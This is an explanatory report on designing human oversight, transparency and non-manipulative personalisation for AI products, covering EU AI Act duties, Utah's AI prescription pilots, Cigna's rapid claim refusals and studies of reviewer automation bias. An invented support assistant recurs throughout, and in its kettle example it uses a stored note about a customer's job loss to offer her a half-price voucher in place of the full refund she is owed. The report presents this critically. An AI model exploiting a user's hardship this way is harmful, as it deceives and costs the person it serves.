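# Guardrails and team routines for human oversight, transparency and non-manipulative personalisation in AI products

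## What these practices are and which rules shape them

Companies that build or run AI products, such as chatbots, shopping assistants and software agents, tend to promise that people stay in control, that users know what they are dealing with, and that products adapt to users for the users' benefit. These aims are usually called human oversight, transparency and non-manipulative personalisation. The practices that support them include limits that engineers build into the software, screens on which staff check the system's decisions, notices to users, tests before a release, and meetings after something goes wrong. Product managers, designers, engineers, lawyers and support staff share the work. The European Union has legally required part of this work since August 2026, and will require more of it for some systems in 2027 and 2028.

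### The three aims

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. That person may be an employee who approves a payment before it is sent, an engineer who can turn a feature off, or a user who cancels an order the system was about to place. In practice, a person may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a support worker who can read every conversation but cannot reverse a refund is able to check the system but not correct it, and a company that describes this worker as "in control" overstates the worker's power.

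Transparency means that people can find out whether they are dealing with an AI system, what it does, what information it holds about them and what part it played in a decision that affects them. Staff need this as much as customers do, because an employee can only judge a decision on the information they have.

Personalisation means changing what a product says, shows or charges according to what it knows or infers about a user. Much of it is harmless and some is plainly useful, such as a shop remembering a customer's shoe size. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. Non-manipulative personalisation adapts to the user without doing any of these things. The data alone rarely determine whether personalisation is manipulative. A shop that knows a customer is short of money could use that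 same fact to show the cheaper kettle first or to push an expensive instalment plan.

### An invented support assistant

To keep the cases and calculations concrete, this report uses a fictional online retailer whose support assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, from late parcels to broken goods. The assistant issues refunds, remembers customers between conversations and recommends products. All figures about the retailer are invented.

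The retailer receives too many requests for employees to check every one. Spending two minutes on each of a day's 10,000 requests would take about 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The retailer could instead have those people answer customers directly. It therefore has to choose what employees review, and most conversations will end without any employee having seen them.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Months earlier she told the assistant that she had lost her job, and its memory now holds a note that she worries about money and accepts the first offer she gets. The assistant offers a voucher worth half the kettle's price. She takes it, although the retailer's own policy entitles her to a full refund. The next day a reviewer happens to open the conversation and finds a polite offer, a quick acceptance and a closed case. Nothing looks wrong,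 because the review screen does not show the memory note. The customer has never seen the note either, and has no reason to suspect that it shaped the offer.

The retailer could truthfully report that a person reviewed this conversation. But the reviewer could not correct for a note that was missing from the screen, and the customer could not contest it because she did not know it existed. Showing the note to both of them would not be enough. The reviewer would also need the power to issue the refund, and the customer, who would then know why she had lost out, would need someone to complain to.

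Reducing manipulation is also one of the official reasons for transparency. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale, deception and fraud among the risks that disclosure should reduce. The reasoning is that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions. This is sensible, but disclosure would not have helped much in the kettle case, because the customer's problem was the note, and she may already have known she was talking to a machine.

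### Principle, guardrail and review routine

A promise can take several forms in an organisation, and people often mistake one for another. One such promise, which would have helped the customer with the kettle, is that the retailer will not use a customer's hardship against them.

As a principle, that is a sentence in a policy document that sets out the company's aim for staff and helps them settle arguments about cases nobody foresaw. It stops nothing by itself, because a sales manager could agree with it and still sincerely regard the half-price voucher as a kindness.

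A guardrail is a limit built into a product or process that blocks, pauses or flags an action without relying on anyone to remember it. Here the engineers might make the memory store reject notes about job loss, debt, illness or bereavement, and cut off the assistant's access to memory while it works out what the retailer owes someone. Such limits apply even at night and in busy periods, but they cover only what their designers thought of. The filter might miss a customer's comment that "it's been a rough spring", or a note the assistant writes after inferring hardship from a sudden switch to the cheapest brands.

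A review routine, which many teams call a ritual, is a recurring practice with a fixed trigger, owner and output. On the first working day of each month (the trigger), the head of support (the owner) reads a sample of conversations in which customers with a right to a refund accepted something else, with the memory notes visible. The output is a written list of decisions to reverse and changes to make to the filter. Reviewers can notice the rough spring, but only late and only in the conversations they sample, and a busy team will be tempted to skip a month's review.

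The retailer needs all three, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The monthly reading turns up phrases for the engineers to add to the filter, the readers can start with the filter's log of blocked notes, and the principle defines what both should catch. Each also requires different evidence that the work was done. The evidence for the principle is its text and the name of whoever approved it. The evidence for the guardrail is a demonstration in which someone tries to store a forbidden note and fails. The evidence for the routine is its written output from the last few months, including the changes that followed. A company that responds to every request for evidence with the policy document probably has no guardrail or routine.

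### Provider and deployer

Who has to follow these practices depends partly on who made the system. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Article 3* page has the legal wording.

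The European Commission explains in its guidelines that a deployer has "authority" over an AI system when it takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it uses it, even if it has no technical control. A retailer whose chatbot runs entirely on a vendor's servers is therefore still a deployer. Its individual employees are not separate deployers, and the company keeps the role when contractors operate the system on its behalf. This also applies to oversight work, so a retailer that sends its review queue to an outside call centre remains the deployer of the assistant.

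The way the retailer obtained its assistant decides the rest:

- If it rents a finished chatbot and uses it as supplied, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The legal information site Lexgo gives the close parallel of a bank that puts a third-party chatbot on its customer-service portal.
- If it builds a chatbot in-house and launches it under its own name, it is a provider, even when the chatbot serves only its own business.
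- If it takes another company's generative system, modifies it, for instance with new training data, and launches the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The original company stays responsible for the original one.

It is less clear who the provider is when a company only puts its logo on an otherwise unchanged chatbot. The definition of a provider combines naming a system with developing it, and the Commission's example combines naming with modifying, so read literally, a logo alone leaves the vendor as the provider. A careful company would take advice and record the answer before launch.

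The invented retailer built its assistant on a language model that it buys from an AI company, and runs it under its own brand. The retailer is therefore both provider and deployer of the assistant, which the guidelines expressly allow, while the AI company is the provider of the underlying model. Providers must design a chatbot so that people know it is one, while deployers must disclose things such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. Moving abroad does not remove these duties, because the Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it.

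### The legal calendar

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were to start on 2 August 2026 for one group of systems and a year later for another. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed both dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier deadline. Lawmakers said they did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were behind schedule. They left the transparency duties in place, but gave systems already on sale four more months to meet one of them.

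| Date | What starts to apply | The invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some forms of manipulation; a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI | Covered |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 | Covered |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026; a new ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate material | Covered, though marking has exceptions |
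| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Not covered as a support tool |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I | Not covered |

The last two rows limit how much the law will do for oversight. Annex III lists sensitive uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* names employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Answering questions about kettles falls under neither, so the Act's oversight duty will probably never apply to the assistant in its present form. Any review the retailer carries out rests on its own promises and on other law. That could change if the assistant began deciding which customers qualify for payment by instalments.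 The law firm Cobalt counts creditworthiness assessment among the Annex III uses, so the new feature would need a fresh legal assessment before launch.

High-risk systems may also have longer to comply than the table suggests. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in service when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cobalt points out that the Regulation does not define how large a change has to be to count as significant. This matters most for software that its makers alter every week, and a company relying on the exception would want a dated record of every design change.

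One duty in the table concerns the people who oversee AI systems, and it already applies in every risk category. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI systems knew enough about them. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to take measures to support that knowledge, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The retailer must therefore take some steps to train its reviewers, but it does not have to show that the training worked.

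The formal status of the guidelines on the transparency duties is slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page now offers the text in every official EU language except Romanian and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are still the best available indication of how regulators will approach it.

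National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's own AI Office supervises a system when one company supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The invented retailer buys its model from another company and is not such a platform, so it would answer to a national authority. Some countries were slow to set up their authorities. Around the time of the amendment, a year after the deadline for designating them, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact point.

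In the United States, state laws and consumer-protection enforcement provide most of the regulation of these practices. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. Federal law could still override these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft bill that would do so for three years, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) showed that the dispute over federal pre-emption was continuing at the end of November.

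## Deciding which decisions need a person

The AI Act leaves the invented retailer largely free to choose what its staff check, and they cannot check all 10,000 requests a day. The team does better to base the choice on the harm a mistake could do. It lists everything the system can decide or do, rates each item by that harm, and assigns a form of oversight that fits the rating. Without a method, a team can easily end up reviewing whatever is easiest to show on a screen or whatever caused the last complaint.

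### Listing and rating the decisions

The list should come from the system's actual permissions, because product descriptions leave things out. If the assistant's connection to the payment system allows a refund of any size, "refund any amount" goes on the list, even if the model's instructions mention only small refunds. Refusals belong on the list too. Telling a customer that her return period has expired is a decision about her money, even though it looks like answering a simple question. The team should also list writing memory notes, since one such note led to the half-price voucher for the cracked kettle. It is better to split an action that covers very different stakes, such as refunds of 15 and 1,500 euros.

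The team then rates each item on severity, reversibility, the number of people affected and their ability to contest the result.

Severity means the worst harm a mistake could plausibly do to the person it affects, rather than the typical harm. A refund that arrives a week late annoys most customers, but a few will miss a rent payment.

Reversibility depends on how fully and how quickly the company can put things right. An undo function in the software doesn't guarantee either. The retailer can reopen a wrongly closed account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed the birthday she ordered the present for.

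The number of people affected matters because small errors add up. One wrong sentence in the standard reply about return rights could cost thousands of customers a few euros each, and a reviewer reading any single conversation would see nothing serious.

Ability to contest covers whether the person would notice the mistake, could find out the reason and has someone to complain to in time. A customer given the wrong delivery date will soon notice, but the customer with the kettle had no way to. In cases like hers, a lack of complaints is not evidence that the system works well.

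Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake, because a severe and permanent harm to one person could come out as "medium". One bad combination of ratings should be enough to decide the matter. For example, the retailer could require prior approval for anything both serious and hard to reverse, whatever the other ratings, and forbid its teams to rely on complaints for anything customers are unlikely to notice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises trials of AI in regulated professions, reasons similarly. It explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. It also writes exclusions into each agreement, so that nobody has to make that judgement in the middle of a case.

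### Forms of oversight

With approval beforehand, a person accepts or refuses each action before it takes effect. This can prevent harm in the individual case, so it is the natural choice for serious and irreversible actions. But customers have to wait, the work grows with every request, and reviewers still miss errors.

A delay with a veto takes less staff time. The system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead after a set time unless someone objects. This suits actions where waiting does no harm, such as cancelling an order that the warehouse will not pack until the evening. The customer can often hold the veto herself, which also makes the decision easier to contest. But silence counts as consent, so an action nobody looked at goes through just like one somebody checked.

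In after-the-fact review, the system acts immediately and a person checks the cases later. This makes sense only if the company can still reverse the action and is willing to. For example, it is useful to review refused refunds the next day, but by the next quarter the company can usually only apologise.

Reviewing a random sample of cases shows how often the system goes wrong, including in cases nobody suspected, but it protects only the few customers whose cases are selected. The selection has to be random because a reviewer who reads only complaints will find more errors per hour but cannot tell how common errors are overall.

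Limits set in advance are guardrails such as a maximum refund or a fixed list of permitted actions. A person exercises judgement once, when setting the limit, and each later case takes almost no effort. But small permitted actions can add up to a large one. A cap of 200 euros on each refund also needs a daily cap, or a fraudster can claim 199 euros fifty times. Permission systems for software agents are a more elaborate version of the same idea.

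A stop control lets an authorised person halt an action, a feature or the whole system. Every product needs one, but it only helps if someone is on duty, notices the problem and knows they are allowed to use it. The retailer also has to decide what happens to half-finished tasks and where customers go for help while the assistant is off.

Most items need a combination. The retailer's list might include these:

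| What the assistant can do | Severity | Reversible | People affected | Customer can contest it | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a delivery date | Low | Yes | One | Yes | Random sample |
| Pay a refund of up to 200 euros | Low | Partly | One | Yes | Caps per refund and per day; random sample |
| Offer a voucher in place of a refund | Medium | Yes, if someone notices | One | Only if she knows her rights | Software must show the full entitlement first; random sample |
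| Cancel an order | Medium | For a few hours | One | Yes | Delay, with the veto held by the customer |
| Refuse a refund above 200 euros | High | Slowly | One | With difficulty | Approval beforehand |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | High | Partly | One | With difficulty | Approval beforehand |
| Use a new standard reply on return rights | Low for each customer | Hardly | Thousands | Rarely | Approval of the wording before release |

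### What the law requires of high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act turns some of this into a legal duty. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

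- understand what it can and cannot do well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The double check is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

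Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to give them the support they need. A junior employee who can see a bad decision but needs a manager's permission to change it probably doesn't have enough authority.

A provider could meet Article 14 with a mixture of the forms of oversight described above, provided the overseers have the five abilities. The article does not generally require a person to approve every decision. The same five abilities are a useful test for the retailer, even though its assistant is not high-risk. The reviewer in the kettle case, for example, could not interpret the offer correctly.

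Companies cannot avoid these duties by having an employee sign off each result, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...". Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that a person in the process cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that a high-risk system must have human oversight to comply, so oversight can hardly also be a way out of the category.

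If the retailer let its assistant assess customers' creditworthiness for payment by instalments, adding an employee who clicks "approve" would therefore not help. Splitting the work between several smaller systems would not help either. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. But a system that does influence decisions may still be high-risk even if a person formally makes every one. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* gives the example of managers who systematically rely on AI rankings or candidate scores.

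The guidelines do not appear to be final, as the European Commission still presents them as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that adoption is due by the end of the year. Even the final version will not bind the courts, so a company could argue for a different reading, but it would be unwise to build a product around one.

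### How many reviewers the retailer needs

Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, after breaks, meetings and training. Each reviewer can then check 120 cases a day, so checking all 10,000 requests would take 84 people (10,000 ÷ 120 = 83.3, rounded up). The earlier estimate of 42 was lower because it was based on two minutes a case and a full eight-hour shift of checking.

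The ratings greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. If 2% of requests could have serious consequences and need approval beforehand, that is 200 a day. The retailer also reviews a random 1% of the other 9,800, which adds 98 cases. Each reviewer can handle 120 cases a day, so three are enough for the total of 298, with room for 62 more.

That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If a serious case takes ten minutes, the 200 approvals need 2,000 minutes and the sample another 294. At 360 minutes per reviewer, the retailer needs seven people. Keeping three reviewers on duty every day means 21 shifts a week. That takes at least five employees working five days each, before allowing for holidays, so a budget for three salaries would leave the approval queue unattended at the weekend.

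The sample also catches few individual mistakes. If the assistant gets 1% of the 9,800 ordinary cases wrong, it makes 98 mistakes a day, and the reviewers see about one of them. Sampling doesn't help the other 97 customers unless the retailer uses what it learns to fix the cause. The sample will contain no errors on roughly 37% of days.

The software that picks out the serious 2% can also miss cases. If it overlooks 20 serious cases a day, they end up among the ordinary ones, where a 1% sample will find about one every five days. Reviewers should therefore record whether each sampled case was in the right group as well as whether the answer was correct. The retailer might also sample more heavily just below its thresholds, such as refused refunds of 150 to 200 euros, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

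### Loosening oversight in stages

A new feature has no record, so it makes sense to check it closely at first and relax the checks as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, described three stages of physician review, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

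1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

It is unclear whether the second stage ends with the 500th patient overall or covers 500 additional ones. The calculations below use the 500th.

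The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages differently. It says two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company may apply to move on only after physicians and the system have agreed in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that must block the prescription or send the patient to a person, for example if the patient is pregnant. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of them each month. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the attached safety protocol, so that protocol should settle any conflict between the two accounts.

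Much of the protection in this pilot comes from limits set in advance. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments, and it may not order pills or treat minors or severe acne. A wrong acne cream can do harm, but usually less than a wrong heart drug, and the patient can stop using it. These limits keep possible harm fairly small at every stage, including the last, when physicians no longer see most prescriptions.

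If the company misses a benchmark, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stops it from advancing. The 95% benchmark is less demanding than it sounds, because Nolla Health had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, as ASCO AI in Oncology noted. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since two physicians may disagree about a case that has more than one reasonable treatment, or may agree on the wrong one. It helps to know how often clinicians agree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot for repeat prescriptions, early data from the State of Utah showed that they agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

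That earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, also shows how a staged plan can be flawed as written. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would check every renewal before issue for the first 250 patients and after issue for the next 1,000, then review 5–10% each month. But the permitted drugs ranged from antihistamines to blood thinners. The system could have passed the first stage mainly on common, easy drugs, then started renewing riskier ones that physicians would check only after the patient had them. The office later changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

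The plan moved slowly. Utah's Medical Board had objected to the system authorising renewals independently (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). After about three months, practitioners were still authorising every request (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page). There had been no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. So neither pilot yet shows that staged loosening is safe, and both are useful mainly as worked examples of how to write the stages down.

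### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes handle 100 cases without one. A short calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be.

Call the true error rate p. The chance that one case is correct is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

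(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about **3/n**.

After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. If the second stage of the acne pilot covers 500 additional patients, the total is 600 and the bound is 0.5%, so the ambiguity makes little difference. Each group of medicines in the Doctronic pilot could reach a bound of 1.2% with 250 clean prescriptions.

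Whether an error rate of 0.6% is good enough depends on the stakes and the volume. At that rate, the retailer's 9,800 ordinary requests a day could include 59 mistakes, which may be tolerable for delivery dates but not for fraud accusations. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer needs 3,000 checked cases without a mistake. Its daily sample of 98 would supply that many in about a month. If the assistant proposes only ten account closures a day, collecting 3,000 cases takes 300 days, so a person should keep approving closures beforehand for most of a year.

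The formula is easy to misuse because it applies only to cases in which the error could have happened. If only 20 of 500 acne patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of about 14%. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, which was the problem with Doctronic's original threshold.

The 3/n bound also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share c of errors, the bound becomes 3/(c × n). With a catch rate of one half, 500 cases with no errors found support a bound of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Once reviewers find an error, 3/n no longer applies. Even if they catch every error, one error in 500 cases raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. Five disagreements in 100 cases, which would just meet Utah's 95% benchmark, are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

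### When to tighten oversight again

Before the retailer relaxes the checks, it should write down which events will bring them back, because by the time something goes wrong, the team will have got used to the lower costs. For example, in the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Any such event immediately pauses independent prescribing and returns the system to full physician review.

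One serious error should be enough for the retailer too. For minor errors, it needs a threshold that chance alone will rarely cross. If the usual error rate is 1%, a daily sample of 98 will contain five or more errors only about once in 300 days, so five in a day is a reasonable trigger. The retailer also needs a weekly or monthly count to catch slower increases, since a rate that gradually rises from 1% to 2% will seldom produce five errors on any one day.

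Teams should also tighten oversight when the system changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new model, rewritten instructions or access to another tool can produce errors that the old version never made, so the count of clean cases restarts at zero for every action the change could affect. The same applies if the retailer starts selling medical devices or opens in another country, because the system's record with kettles is a poor guide to how it will handle the new requests. A rise in complaints, or in customers asking for a person, is also a reason to look more closely, but a fall is weak evidence of improvement where customers cannot see the mistakes.

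Any reviewer should be able to tighten the checks immediately, but loosening them should require a named manager's approval and a written reason. The retailer also needs enough reviewers to handle the extra work that tighter checks create. Its current three have room for only 62 more cases a day, so it would need four more people for reviewers to approve a category of 500 daily cases in advance again. If it can't find them, it has to switch that feature off and send those customers to ordinary support.

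## Designing human review that catches errors

Even a retailer with enough reviewers depends on them to notice when the assistant is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes this harder. A reviewer may let a doubtful refusal stand because they think the assistant has probably checked, or stop looking closely after a hundred correct answers in a row. This can happen to diligent reviewers too, because trusting an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 is usually sensible. The habit does harm in the other five cases, which are the ones reviewers are there to catch.

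Some people instead distrust algorithms, especially after seeing one fail, and change correct answers. This can deny a customer a valid refund, which does the same harm as if the algorithm had made the mistake.

### The conditions of real review

Reviewers need enough time to examine the case, access to the evidence behind the decision, the competence to judge it, the authority to reject it, and confidence that rejecting it will not count against them. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. The reviewer in the kettle case may have had enough time, but the memory note was not on the screen.

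The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to define when a person's involvement counts. UK law puts extra restrictions and safeguards on significant decisions about people if no human had a meaningful part in them. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person should:

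- review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every such decision, along with a record of how the person took part. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave the other decisions unreviewed. The retailer's 1% random sample helps it measure quality, but the other 99% of decisions are still automated. A person who steps in only after a complaint does not count either. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* treats that as "human intervention", a safeguard that follows an automated decision.

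Most of the assistant's work, such as giving delivery dates, is unlikely to be significant in this sense. Closing a customer's account might be, and so might a personalised offer, since the ICO says discriminatory offers can significantly affect people's choices.

The guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the code will also draw on evidence about AI agents that the regulator collected until 20 November.

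The draft's list, which the ICO does not present as complete, leaves out how many minutes a reviewer should have and what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the system. In Data Protection Report's (2019) summary of the ICO's earlier position, reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, and companies should flag reviewers who routinely agree with it and cannot show that they assessed the cases.

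Leaving people out of significant decisions can be expensive. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty under the EU's equivalent law. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cost the drivers income. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. A retailer whose assistant closes accounts for suspected fraud faces a similar decision about human involvement, although a customer usually has less to lose than a driver.

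### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system the US health insurer Cigna used to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. When a claim was for something not on the list, it went to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees said doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

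Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending three minutes on each of that doctor's claims would have taken about 6,050 hours, which is roughly two months of full-time work for 18 doctors.

These reviewers were qualified physicians and formally made the decision, but they lacked time and evidence, and their monthly scorecards showed how fast they had cleared cases. Cigna could not rely on patients to find the mistakes either, because it expected only 5% of them to appeal. One patient who appealed was a doctor whom Cigna had refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

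Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they affected who paid, not whether patients received care.

A congressional committee and regulators questioned Cigna in May 2023. The company told ProPublica that it welcomed the chance to explain the process. Two members of its health plans also sued in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim.

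Cigna's reviewers also faced time pressure outside PxDx. In a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' campaign group, former Cigna medical director Day described dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Colleagues wrote to her that "we can't do these cases in four minutes", at least not well. Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, and these reviewers still thought it too short. A company can find the right figure only by timing careful reviews of its own cases.

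### How reviewers behave in experiments

Better conditions would have helped at Cigna, but reviewers also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, which made the fair grade easy to work out. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked them for their own grade.

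When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up on average about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

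Teachers did not correct the generous grades well, though. They were off by an average of 1.8 to 1.9 points, more than for the harsh grades. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off, so both groups on average removed only part of an error that the checklist made plain. The AI label made this worse in one direction, but the teachers would have reviewed a colleague's grades imperfectly too.

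It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI look competent, but when asked after the grading, teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader. The effect was clearest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although some group differences were uncertain. Each teacher graded one invented case in a survey, without time pressure or a real student. Even so, a retailer should worry about harsh errors in particular, because a reviewer may see the assistant's wrongful refusal of a refund as rigour.

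The type of error matters even more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the source table on screen. Each person saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by applying a definition, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

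The retailer's most serious errors probably resemble that last group. A reviewer can easily compare a refund with the price on a receipt, but has to know and apply the rules to decide whether a cracked kettle falls under the returns policy or the manufacturer's guarantee. These participants were not specialists, so trained reviewers might do better, but a retailer shouldn't assume so without testing them.

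A fluent written explanation can persuade reviewers whether or not its conclusion is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when rejecting an idea. The written rationales increased this reliance but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. There were also signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

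Some errors are almost impossible to see in a single case. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios. They had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, but when the AI favoured one racial group, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

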